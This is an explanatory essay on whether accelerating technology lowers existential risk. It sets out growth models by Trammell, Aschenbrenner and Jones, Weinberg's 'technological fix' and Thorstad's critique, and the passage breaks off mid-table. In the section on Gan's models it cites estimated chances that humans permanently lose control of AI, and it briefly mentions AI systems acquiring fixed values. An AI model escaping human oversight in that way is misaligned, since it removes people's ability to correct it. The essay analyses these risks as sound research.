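# Is more technology the cure for technological risk?

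## What does the claim that technology cures technological risk say?

Technological risk is the danger that human inventions create, whether through accident, misuse or their intended use. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples, because each might kill more people than earlier inventions could. Some people respond by calling for restraint, such as treaties, bans or slower research. Others think the remedy is more technology, and that a society worried about its inventions should invent faster. Investors, economists, programmers and AI companies all defend this second view, though they often mean different things by it.

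The British astronomer Martin Rees has warned since 2002 that a terrorist or a careless laboratory could start a pandemic. He publicly bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, in an event beginning by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017, for $400. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), the two men explain why they put off settling the bet when it fell due. Most experts thought that Covid-19 had jumped from animals to humans, but Rees and Pinker could not dismiss a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan.

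In the wager, Pinker argued that an attack was unlikely because few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a virus. Another reply to Rees is that the danger is real and the remedy is faster vaccines. On this view, if somebody may one day release a new pathogen, the world will need to detect it within days and vaccinate against it within weeks, which only faster biotechnology can make possible. Andreessen (2023) puts the idea briefly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*: "We had a problem of pandemics, so we invented vaccines." Rees and Pinker rank the arrival of Covid vaccines within a year among the greatest achievements of science, but add that after forty years there was still no vaccine for AIDS.

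### The argument in steps

Without its examples, the reply runs as follows.

1. The danger already exists, or somebody will create it whatever we do.
2. Only new technology can remove the danger.
3. Faster technological progress brings that technology sooner.
4. Therefore we should speed up technological progress.

Under Premise 1, the dangers either exist already or are "coming anyway". Natural pandemics and nuclear arsenals exist today. Engineered pathogens able to end civilisation belong in the second group, and people who fear them often accept the premise as readily as people who want to speed up technological development. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who warns about such pathogens, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he sees few plausible futures in which humanity never learns to build them. Rees expresses the same worry more loosely, saying that if something can be done,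 "someone, somewhere, will do it".

Premise 2 depends on the word "only". Asteroids fit it well, since a treaty can't stop one. Pinker, in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, points out that astronomers can track large asteroids and engineers could nudge one off course, whereas our ancestors could do nothing. He also cites the physicist David Deutsch's point that before people learned to make fire, some of them must have frozen to death on top of the materials that would have saved them. But Pinker's remedies for nuclear war are largely political, and include stronger international institutions, taking missiles off alert and verified cuts in arsenals.

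Premise 3 is about time. James Pethokoukis, in his Faster, please! newsletter essay *AI acceleration*, supposes that safe AI lies ten steps away. A society that takes those steps in five years spends less time exposed to danger than one that takes them in twenty. He draws on a formal growth model by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who conclude that concern for long-term survival should usually favour speed.

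Someone can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because general progress also brings new dangers sooner. Step 4 follows only if the earlier protection outweighs the earlier danger, an assumption that defenders of the argument often leave unstated.

### Four versions

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, defends general acceleration, which means speeding up all technological progress, in dangerous and protective technology alike. In his manifesto, he writes that economic growth has three sources: population, natural resources and technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth for ever, because rich societies are losing population and resources have sharp limits. Markets reward invention and invention enlarges markets, so each strengthens the other, and he wants people to drive this process deliberately. He then lists problems that technology has solved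 (starvation with the Green Revolution, darkness with electric light, pandemics with vaccines) and concludes that more technology can solve every material problem, including those that technology caused.

Andreessen argues that slowing AI kills people, and he calls the deaths it could otherwise have prevented "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" among the bad ideas that he says have demoralised society, along with the precautionary principle, the rule that a possibly harmful innovation should wait for evidence of its safety. He blames that rule for the failure to build nuclear power stations on a large scale. The manifesto therefore relies almost entirely on premise 2, which it treats as having no exceptions, and makes little use of premise 1. Andreessen does concede some danger elsewhere. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the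 world* (2023), he rejects four common fears about AI but accepts a fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things, and adds that the same is true of every tool since fire and rocks. Horowitz and Andreessen took listeners' questions on the manifesto in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), an episode their investment firm reissued in January 2026.

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, asks for selective acceleration of technologies that help people defend themselves and that spread power widely, such as air filtration and open-source vaccines. This version relies on a narrower form of premise 3, that faster progress helps when it is in protective technology. Buterin also uses premise 1 to explain why he does not simply ask everyone to slow down. He argues that whoever "cheats" on a slowdown gets ahead, so restraint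 can work for a while, as it has with nuclear non-proliferation, but not for ever.

AI laboratories offer a third position, which is to build the dangerous technology first in order to learn how to make it safe. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) applies a form of this position to biology. The company's own tests show that advanced models can give meaningful help with biological work, and it expects these abilities to spread. OpenAI proposes to give vetted institutions the strongest defensive tools before less responsible actors can use similar ones for harm, and to learn from testing and supervised use which safeguards work.

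Virologists had already reasoned in this way about influenza. In 2011, groups in the Netherlands and the United States made the H5N1 virus more virulent and more transmissible. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" experiments said that they would keep science ahead of natural mutation, so that vaccines would be ready in time. Critics replied that the altered virus might escape or that a terrorist might release it. The supporters' argument relies on a special form of premise 2, in which the knowledge that protects people comes only from handling the danger itself.

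The remaining version of the claim is that a country should build a dangerous technology because a rival will build it anyway. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of the growth model, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the first country to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could gain a decisive military and economic advantage. He feared that China would steal the research from poorly guarded American laboratories. As Pethokoukis recounts, the text closes with the physicist James Chadwick's memory of the spring of 1941, when he realised that a nuclear bomb was "not only possible — it was inevitable" and that some country would build one. This argument depends almost entirely on the "coming anyway" half of premise 1. Its aim is also to decide who controls the dangerous technology rather than to remove the danger, and Aschenbrenner himself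 warns that an international race would make the transition to superintelligence extremely risky. Andreessen's manifesto makes a milder version of the argument, that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals.

### The technological fix

The general idea predates these writers. According to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), the physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. Weinberg had helped design the first nuclear reactors during the Second World War and then ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. He spread the phrase through speeches, essays and committee work when he wanted the large government laboratories to turn towards social problems. Johnston distinguishes a modest sense of the term, solving a problem by engineering, from Weinberg's more contentious suggestion that engineering may be inherently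 better for dealing with problems usually seen as social or political.

*Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) contrasts social problems with technical projects. A social problem exists because many people each behave in a way that harms society, so a reformer must persuade or compel all of them to change. A technical project needs far fewer decisions. For example, once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the scientists was comparatively simple. A technological fix either removes the social problem without changing anybody's attitudes or makes it easier to resolve. Weinberg's examples include safer cars in place of campaigns for better driving, and desalinated seawater in place of appeals to use less water. Another is the intrauterine contraceptive device, which a woman has to decide on only once, while the pill requires a decision every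 day.

Weinberg's boldest example was war. Religious leaders had long urged people to love their neighbours, with little success, but he argued that the hydrogen bomb left people "no rational alternative to peace". He granted that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", holding only until something disturbs them, and that they often replace one social problem with another. He considered the peace of the hydrogen bomb unstable in the short term because an aggressor still had a large advantage, and in the long term because some nations were rich and others poor. He proposed more technology for both problems, with civil defence to counter the aggressor's advantage and cheap nuclear energy to reduce the inequality. Yet he ended by agreeing with his critics that "technology will never replace social engineering", though he thought it could widen reformers' options and give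 them more time.

Four decades later, in December 2008, Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University proposed three rules in *Nature* for judging when such fixes work. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them, with vaccination as the example of success and the teaching of reading as the contrast.

Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule is that the technology itself must contain most of the cause and effect that leads from problem to solution. A vaccine does, so it works reliably even in a badly run health system. The next rule is that people must be able to judge the technology's effects by fairly uncontroversial measures, because visible success lets doctors, parents, schools, insurers and regulators work toward the same goal. The last rule is that research is most likely to be decisive when it improves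 a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccination has had such a core for more than two centuries. The teaching of reading lacks one because no method has stayed dominant, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century. When a problem doesn't meet the rules, they advise governments to present research as a long-term exploration with a substantial chance of failure.

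Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) later formalized the rules as a screening step in a government's wider process for choosing technologies. The rules let us test premise 2 of the numbered argument one danger at a time, whereas Andreessen asserts it for all dangers at once.

### Basic terms

- A *dual-use technology* serves both protection and harm. DNA synthesis helps researchers to develop vaccines, and in 2018 a team in Edmonton used it to recreate the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that somebody could recreate smallpox.

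- The *offence-defence balance* is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. Technological Metamodernism's *d/acc* gives the example of Switzerland, where the mountains make invasion costly without preventing trade.

- An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, but a pandemic that just reached the million casualties of Rees's bet would not.

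- The *hazard rate* is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom *Exaggerating the risks* quotes, argues that the rate of extinction from natural causes cannot exceed 0.1 percent per century, because humanity and similar species have lasted too long for that.

- *Cumulative risk* is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the higher it is, the lower the chance of long-term survival. If the rate starts at 0.1 percent per century and halves every century, the sum never passes 0.2 percent and survival is very likely. If the rate stays at 0.1 percent, the sum reaches 1 after a thousand centuries, when the chance of having survived is about 37 percent, and it goes on growing.

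- *State risk* accrues for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Two nuclear powers whose weapons could not survive a surprise attack would each feel pressure to strike first, and every further year in that position would add to the danger.

- *Transition risk* comes from making or deploying a new discovery, however long one waits beforehand; the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it step risk. Rees once raised the possibility that a particle collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. If that danger were real, it would come from running the experiment, and ten years of mere waiting would not reduce it.

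## Can faster progress lower the total risk of catastrophe?

Speeding up all technology brings both protection and danger sooner, so anyone who recommends it needs a reason to expect the protection to outweigh the danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) offers the most developed argument for expecting this, and Pethokoukis relies on it in his case for faster AI. The paper argues that a society that moves faster spends less time at each dangerous stage, and that it becomes willing to give up more for safety as it grows richer. It acknowledges that faster progress may raise the danger in the short run.

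Aschenbrenner's solo paper *Existential risk and growth* (2020) modelled an economy that divides its research between consumption and safety. With moderate parameters, the risk first rises and then falls. Faster growth makes the early years more dangerous but improves the odds of surviving in the long run. His September 2019 draft also described a case in which catastrophe may be impossible to avert, because the risk grows steeply with the size of the economy and safety research soon yields less and less. By 2024, he and Trammell had moved to a simpler model in which technology grows at a given rate and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety.

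The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) now focuses on which growth rate minimizes cumulative risk, and concludes that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk up to that rate, beyond which people have to trade one against the other. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest rate can be finite because running many risky experiments at once may add danger.

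This claim is more modest than the two economists' general argument for faster progress in 2024. It implies that some growth is safer than none, but leaves open whether current growth is below or above the safest rate. 2PM omits this uncertainty and tells executives that waiting does not eliminate risk and that they have to "outrun" it.

### Less time at each level

Let A be the overall level of technology, and let δ(A) be the hazard rate at that level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define technology broadly, so a given level might include a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, but also the ability to detect new diseases, make vaccines and organise quarantines. They even count advances in game theory that make nuclear war less likely. Moving up a level can therefore raise or lower the hazard rate. They assume only that the rate never reaches zero and that humanity passes through the levels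 in a fixed order.

The chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe of its own making is

survival = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ dt

and X is cumulative risk. If X is 0.5, the chance of survival is 61 percent. If X is 5, it is 0.7 percent, and if X is infinite, catastrophe is certain.

The next step is to add up the same risk by level of technology instead of by year. The time that humanity spends crossing a small stretch of technology dA equals the length of the stretch divided by the speed of progress, dA/dt. Therefore

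X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Speed is now in the denominator. Suppose a stage of technology carries a hazard of 0.2 percent a year and lasts fifty years. It adds 0.1 to X, which gives humanity a 90 percent chance of getting through it. At double the speed, the stage is just as dangerous per year but lasts only twenty-five years, so it adds 0.05 and the chance rises to 95 percent.

People living through an acceleration may well see the danger grow, because more dangerous levels of technology arrive earlier. In this model, their chances of long-term survival would not have fallen, because humanity was going to pass through those levels anyway. The result depends on that premise and on the gain in technology lasting. If technology jumps ahead for a few years and then falls back to its old path, people face the dangers of the higher level without leaving the lower one any sooner, and cumulative risk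 can rise.

When the cumulative hazard X is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, because catastrophe is certain with or without it. A permanent acceleration can still help. Suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows linearly, the hazard rate falls like 1/t and X is infinite. If technology grows with the square of time, the hazard rate falls like 1/t², X is finite, and humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe.

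If technology stagnates forever, by contrast, the hazard rate stays where it is and X grows without limit. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving five thousand years is below 1 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers again, and after enough repetitions, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

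The hazard rate might not stay constant if technology stopped advancing. Governments can dismantle weapons or sign treaties with the technology they already have. One objection in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, was that halting growth might bring the hazard close to zero. That depends on where today's danger comes from. If all research stopped tomorrow, existing nuclear arsenals would remain, but the danger from experiments now under way would mostly disappear. For dangers from experiments, Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves find that the effect of faster progress is ambiguous.

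### Why a richer society might buy more safety

The argument about time gives no reason to expect that the hazard rate will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, somebody who relies on that argument alone must speed up progress in the "blind hope" that the trend reverses. They therefore add a planner who can spend on safety, and look for the conditions under which the planner spends enough.

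In this second model, the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here A is the most that society could consume with its technology, and x is the fraction that it does consume. People give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky ways of producing goods. If x is 0.9, for example, they give up a tenth of what they could have consumed. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the danger.

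The exponents α and β describe how technology and sacrifice affect the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept the pessimist's point about history by making α positive, so that better technology increases the risk when x stays the same. They also require β to be greater than both 1 and α. The first condition means that each further sacrifice adds less safety than the one before. The second means that a society can always make itself safer by keeping its consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If β were smaller than α, only a fall in consumption towards zero could prevent catastrophe.

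How much the planner sacrifices depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by half when γ is 1 and by almost two thirds when γ is 1.5. When γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good consumption alone can make life. If a life barely worth living is set at zero and γ is 1.5, the ceiling is 2. A person who consumes a hundred times as much as in that barely worthwhile life is already at 1.8, so they can gain little from consuming more but could lose a great deal in a catastrophe.

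On the planner's best path, giving up a little more consumption must cost exactly as much as the safety it buys is worth. In symbols,

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v

where C is actual consumption and v is the value of civilisation's future. The left side is the benefit of raising consumption by a given percentage, and the right side is the damage from the extra risk.

When γ is greater than 1, the left side shrinks towards zero as people grow richer, while v approaches its ceiling. The hazard rate δ must therefore shrink towards zero too. It falls exponentially, so cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive. When γ is less than 1, C^(1−γ) and v grow at the same pace, so the hazard rate settles at a constant and catastrophe is certain. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls only like 1/t, too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite.

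The hazard rate therefore follows an inverted U as a society grows richer. Poor societies adopt risky technologies as they arrive, because they badly want the goods and have less of a future to protect. Later they become rich enough to make large sacrifices for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. They have also applied it to pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the turning point as a "pivot to safety".

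Expected growth, like past growth, leads the planner to adopt stricter safety policy. If people foresee a richer future, they have more reason to protect it now, before the extra wealth arrives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this effect to giving future generations more weight in today's decisions, as some philosophers and economists advocate. In their model, raising the level of technology by some percentage affects safety policy in much the same way as lowering the planner's discount rate by a similar percentage.

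The condition on γ is somewhat doubtful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics and cite several studies for values above 1. But economists infer these values from the choices people make at present levels of wealth, and the model applies them to societies many times richer. In the model, humanity's long-term survival depends on γ staying above 1 at those levels of wealth.

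### What ten years are worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with a numerical example that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, γ is 1.5, α is 1 and β is 2. They choose the remaining numbers so that the hazard rate today is about 0.1 percent a year, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard rate peaks at 0.18 percent about twenty-five years from now and then declines. They picked that date to make the graph easy to read, not as a forecast. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent.

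Now suppose that the world leaps ten years forward at once, so that technology is suddenly 22 percent more advanced. Humanity skips ten years of risk. Starting at 0.1 percent and growing by 2 percent a year, those ten years would have added

0.001 × ∫ e^(0.02t) dt, from t = 0 to 10, = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

to cumulative risk. Removing them multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011. Survival therefore rises from 65 percent to about 65.7 percent, a gain of 0.7 percentage points.

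The gain is small because a ten-year leap removes only ten years of exposure to a risk that lasts for centuries. A survival chance of 65 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.43, of which only about 0.035 comes before the peak. Nearly all the rest builds up over the centuries afterwards, because the hazard rate eventually falls by just 0.4 percent a year.

For policy, the size of the effect matters more than its direction. No government can advance all of the world's technology by ten years overnight. Even raising growth from 2 to 2.2 percent for a decade would be a remarkable achievement, and it would advance technology by only one year and improve the chance of survival by about 0.07 percentage points. A measure that reduced the hazard rate by a tenth at every date would raise survival by almost 3 percentage points, four times as much as the ten-year leap.

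By the same arithmetic, the benefit of the leap would disappear if it required a project with a 1.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A complete ten-year halt in technological progress, followed by a return to normal growth, would lower the chance of survival by about 0.65 percentage points. The economic losses would be enormous, but the halt would improve the chance of survival overall if people used it to remove slightly more than 1 percent of risk that they could not otherwise have removed. Someone who opposes a short pause in one technology because time itself is dangerous can therefore point to only a small loss in this example.

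If the present hazard were higher, at 1 percent a year, ten years would carry about ten times as much risk, and shortening that period would be worth far more. People's views about speed therefore depend heavily on how much danger they think existing technology, rather than future technology, poses today.

### When safety keeps its own calendar

In the argument about time, all technology moves along one path and acceleration only increases the speed, so vaccines, gene synthesis, missile defences and computer security all arrive sooner by the same proportion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this limitation and give a counterexample in which faster progress is fatal.

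Suppose that the hazard rate is A times x, where A is the level of technology. Here x represents policies and tools that make the world steadily safer over time, however fast other technology advances, rather than the share of income that people consume. Let x equal 1/(1+t)² and A equal (1+t)^k, where a higher k means faster growth. The hazard rate is then (1+t)^(k−2), and its total over all time is 1/(1−k) if k is below 1 and infinite otherwise.

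| Growth of technology (k) | Cumulative risk (X) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (stagnation) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1.5 | infinite | 0 |

Accelerating from 0.5 to 1.5 thus reduces the chance of survival from 14 percent to zero. Every increase in speed does harm here, and stagnation is the safest choice in the table. In the earlier model, stagnation made catastrophe certain. The results differ entirely because of what does not speed up with the acceleration.

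Real safety measures lie between these extremes. Better computers speed up vaccine design, but researchers must still wait to see whether trial volunteers fall ill. Diplomats need years to negotiate an inspection regime, and inspectors need years to learn the work. The more protection depends on such slow processes, the closer the world is to the counterexample.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, similarly criticises the one-dimensional treatment of technology and studies a single AI company that can choose a direction as well as a speed. The company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and research that makes them safer. At full speed, only 5 percent of computing power goes to safety, and the company takes eighteen months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the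 best human experts at nearly everything. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during that period, a figure taken from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. If the company moves computing power from customers to safety research and spends most of it early, the chance falls to 51 percent. Every new capability still arrives on its original date, so the reduction comes entirely from the change of direction.

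Delay can help in the same setting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) describes a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then repeats the full-speed path of development up to a year late. The later models face a larger stock of safety knowledge, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Gan counts the danger of waiting, since a model already in use can do harm every month, but in this case the extra knowledge outweighs it. All these percentages follow from assumed levels of danger, and the benefit of waiting disappears if safety research achieves little. They still show that a slower path can be safer when safety knowledge needs time to build up.

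Advocates of speed often overlook this condition. *Faster, please!* concludes from the model that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all", but slowing AI alone differs from slowing everything at the same rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall speed of research.

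### Will anyone pay for the safety?

The falling half of the Kuznets curve depends on a planner who spends the right amount. This planner can value the future less than the present, and in the numerical example discounts it by 2 percent a year, but acts for the whole world. A real government bears the full burden of its own spending and shares the benefit with every other country, so it has reason to spend too little, however rich it becomes.

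The sacrifices are also very large. In the example, the fraction of potential income that people consume falls by at least 1.2 percent a year once the planner starts to act. After a century, society gives up 70 percent or more of what it could consume. People are still about twice as well off as at the turning point, because technology has improved, but no existing state has asked anything like this of its citizens to prevent a disaster that has never happened. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. They consider this far below the true sacrifice, because it leaves out income that people forgo because of regulation and money spent against smaller disasters that also helps against the largest ones. Even a thousand times as much would be only a tenth of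 a percent of output.

Critics have suggested several reasons why the pivot might not come. One objection in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* is that the danger comes from conflict and competition rather than a lack of money for safety. Two rich rivals may go on building weapons because each fears the other. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that risk will not decline if countries cannot coordinate, or if AI systems acquire fixed values before anyone recognises the danger. In that last case, society might become willing to pay for safety only after money could no longer help.

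Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or even reverse their result, citing Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on catastrophic risk even by conventional standards. They reply that imperfect governments may still respond to greater wealth in the right direction. Slower progress would be safer only if policy failed badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of greater wealth. Whether it would depends on how governments behave, and the model contains no evidence on that.

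### The "time of perils"

Both models are based on the idea that humanity is going through a uniquely dangerous period that will end if people survive it. The astronomer Carl Sagan called it a "time of perils", and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have held similar views. On this view, humans have become powerful enough to destroy themselves but have not yet made themselves secure.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to believe this. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he argues that high estimates of risk usually weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose that humanity faces a 20 percent chance of extinction in every century. It would then survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating all of this century's risk would raise that average only to five, because the danger would return in the next century. Saving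 the present generation secures a vast future only if later centuries are much safer, so the case for reducing risk now depends mostly on the time of perils hypothesis. *High risk, low reward*, a later version published in a philosophy journal, makes the same challenge.

According to a *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as the best argument for a time of perils, but he finds a gap in it. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, the danger comes from consumption, so a society removes the source when it shifts spending from consumption to safety. But the most worrying dangers plausibly come from the growth of technology. A laboratory that learns to build a deadlier virus creates a danger even if nobody consumes more as a result.

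Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that the criticism applies to the earlier draft and that their current model withstands it. They have a point, because the hazard rate now rises with technology and can still eventually fall. But the new model's safety comes from assuming that β exceeds α, meaning that enough money and regulation can always more than offset the dangers of new technology. They defend this mainly by observing that otherwise catastrophe would be unavoidable and the speed of progress could not affect the chance of permanent survival. That shows why the assumption matters for the argument, but not that it is true. In conference slides from January 2025, they remark that people have defended the time of perils "surprisingly little, for its importance".

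Their conclusion then resembles a bet. Speed helps if the danger eventually ends, and if it never ends, speed does no harm to the chance of permanent survival, which is zero anyway. The weakness of the bet is that most people also care how long humanity lasts, even if it does not last for ever. If γ in the numerical example is 0.5 instead of 1.5, catastrophe comes eventually whether growth continues or technology stops. With continued growth, the hazard rate settles at 0.5 percent a year, which leaves humanity with an expected 200 years from then on. If technology stopped at today's hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the expected time would be a thousand years.

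A similar doubt appears in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum thread where one reader suggested that the argument fails if the risk peaks high enough. The height of the peak doesn't matter for permanent survival, because the only way to reach safety is to pass through the peak, and doing so faster is safer. But for someone who mainly wants the next few centuries to go well, it may be wiser to avoid the rise in risk altogether. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in the slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

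### Why this is not a case against regulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner deny that their model supports people who want governments to leave technology alone. In the model, wealth makes the world safer largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe", and a ban on a dangerous process is one of the sacrifices that x represents. They say that Marc Andreessen's manifesto could be read as saying that x should never fall far below 1, and that nothing in their paper supports such a view. They advise welcoming general progress and backing safety measures that are well targeted and do little to slow broad technological growth.

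The numbers in their example support their claim. If x stayed at 1 for ever, the hazard rate would rise by 2 percent a year and catastrophe would eventually be certain, with a 50 percent chance of it happening within about 135 years. A ten-year leap in technology would shorten that to about 126 years.

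## Does speed help when the danger lies in the discovery itself?

Speed lowers state risk because it shortens the time that humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology. It does not lower transition risk, which doesn't depend on how long humanity spends at any level. People can avoid the danger of an experiment by never running it or by taking the time to make it safer first, but not by running it sooner.

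### Russian roulette

In *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016), the economist Charles Jones compares research to Russian roulette. Almost every new idea makes people richer, but there is a small chance that the next one will kill them. Jones's 2013 draft of *Life and Growth* reduces the problem to one person per generation, who either does research or stops. Research raises consumption by a fraction g, but with probability π it kills the researcher. Stopping is safe and leaves consumption where it is. Research is worth the risk as long as, approximately,

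g > π ÷ (1−π) × v

where v is the value of a period of life, measured in multiples of what the person consumes in that period. Suppose that research raises consumption by 2 percent and that v is 6. The person should then accept a risk of death of up to about 0.33 percent. If v is 20, the limit falls to 0.1 percent.

The long-run outcome depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, so the acceptable risk keeps shrinking until some generation stops research altogether. If γ is below 1, v stays constant, and research that was worth the risk at the start remains so forever. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, a γ above 1 leads rich societies to spend on safety while they keep growing, but in Jones's simple model they can become safer only by stopping research.

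Jones also builds a richer model, in which scientists can work on ideas that save lives, such as new medicines and anti-lock brakes. In that model, growth in consumption never ends, but it might slow from 4 percent a year to 1 percent as scientists move into life-saving work.

Jones (2024) applies the same trade-off to artificial intelligence in *The AI Dilemma*. In the working-paper version (Jones, 2023), society runs a powerful AI for T years. Consumption grows at a yearly rate g, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk. Society should switch the AI off once v, the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, reaches g/δ. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000.

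He then assumes growth of 10 percent a year, a deliberately generous figure, and an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, which he admits he made up. Society should then stop when v reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes forty years, by which time people consume 55 times as much and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, by which time consumption has grown 57 percent and the total risk has been 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should never switch the AI on, for either value of γ.

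Suppose the AI works twice as fast, so that each year brings twice the growth and twice the danger. With γ at 1, society gets its 55-fold increase in twenty years instead of forty, and the risk of extinction along the way is still one in three. The pace doesn't change the cumulative risk, which only the decision to stop limits.

### Many discoveries at once

In Jones's models, a discovery is equally dangerous whether it comes alone or alongside others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat this as one case among several. For transition risk, their 2024 paper makes the hazard rate proportional to the speed of technological progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If progress doubles in speed, each year becomes 2^ζ times as dangerous. But each discovery takes half as long, so the risk per discovery is multiplied by only 2^(ζ−1).

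If ten discoveries each carry a 1 percent risk at the present pace, humanity's chance of surviving all ten is about 90 percent. If ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, that chance stays at about 90 percent at any pace. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace doubles each risk to 2 percent, and the chance of survival falls to about 82 percent. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the pace cuts each risk to about 0.7 percent, and the chance rises to about 93 percent.

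ζ could exceed 1 if rushed laboratories have no time to learn from one another's accidents, or fall below 1 if discoveries that arrive together partly cancel one another's dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate ζ, and it probably differs between fields.

Permanently halving the pace of technological progress delays discoveries but doesn't prevent them, so when ζ is 1 the cumulative risk stays the same. Stopping for good prevents all later discoveries, so it is always the safest path when transition risk is the only risk.

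These calculations leave out any reaction to the danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a society that is already giving up consumption for safety gives up more when discoveries come faster. A brief acceleration then lowers cumulative risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β ÷ (γ−1)

where β measures, as before, how strongly sacrifice reduces risk. With their earlier values of 2 for β and 1.5 for γ, the limit on ζ is 5. For a society that has not yet begun to make sacrifices, it stays at 1.

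The higher limit depends heavily on an assumption about what precautions cost. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens protects against twenty experiments as well as it does against two, so running the experiments at the same time saves money by shortening the monitoring period. Protective equipment doesn't bring the same saving, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the saving, and they call the model "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk.

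### A safest speed

The real world has both kinds of risk. Suppose humanity needs a hundred more discoveries to become secure and makes r of them a year. Until then, it faces a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year from existing weapons and pathogens. Each discovery also carries a risk of 0.05 percent times r, so discoveries are more dangerous when they come faster. This corresponds to a ζ of 2.

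The hundred discoveries take 100/r years, and the background hazard over that time adds 0.001 × 100/r, or 0.1/r. The discoveries themselves add 100 × 0.0005 × r, or 0.05r. Cumulative risk is therefore

X = 0.1/r + 0.05r

| Discoveries a year (r) | Background risk | Risk from discoveries | Cumulative risk (X) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 1.005 | 37% |
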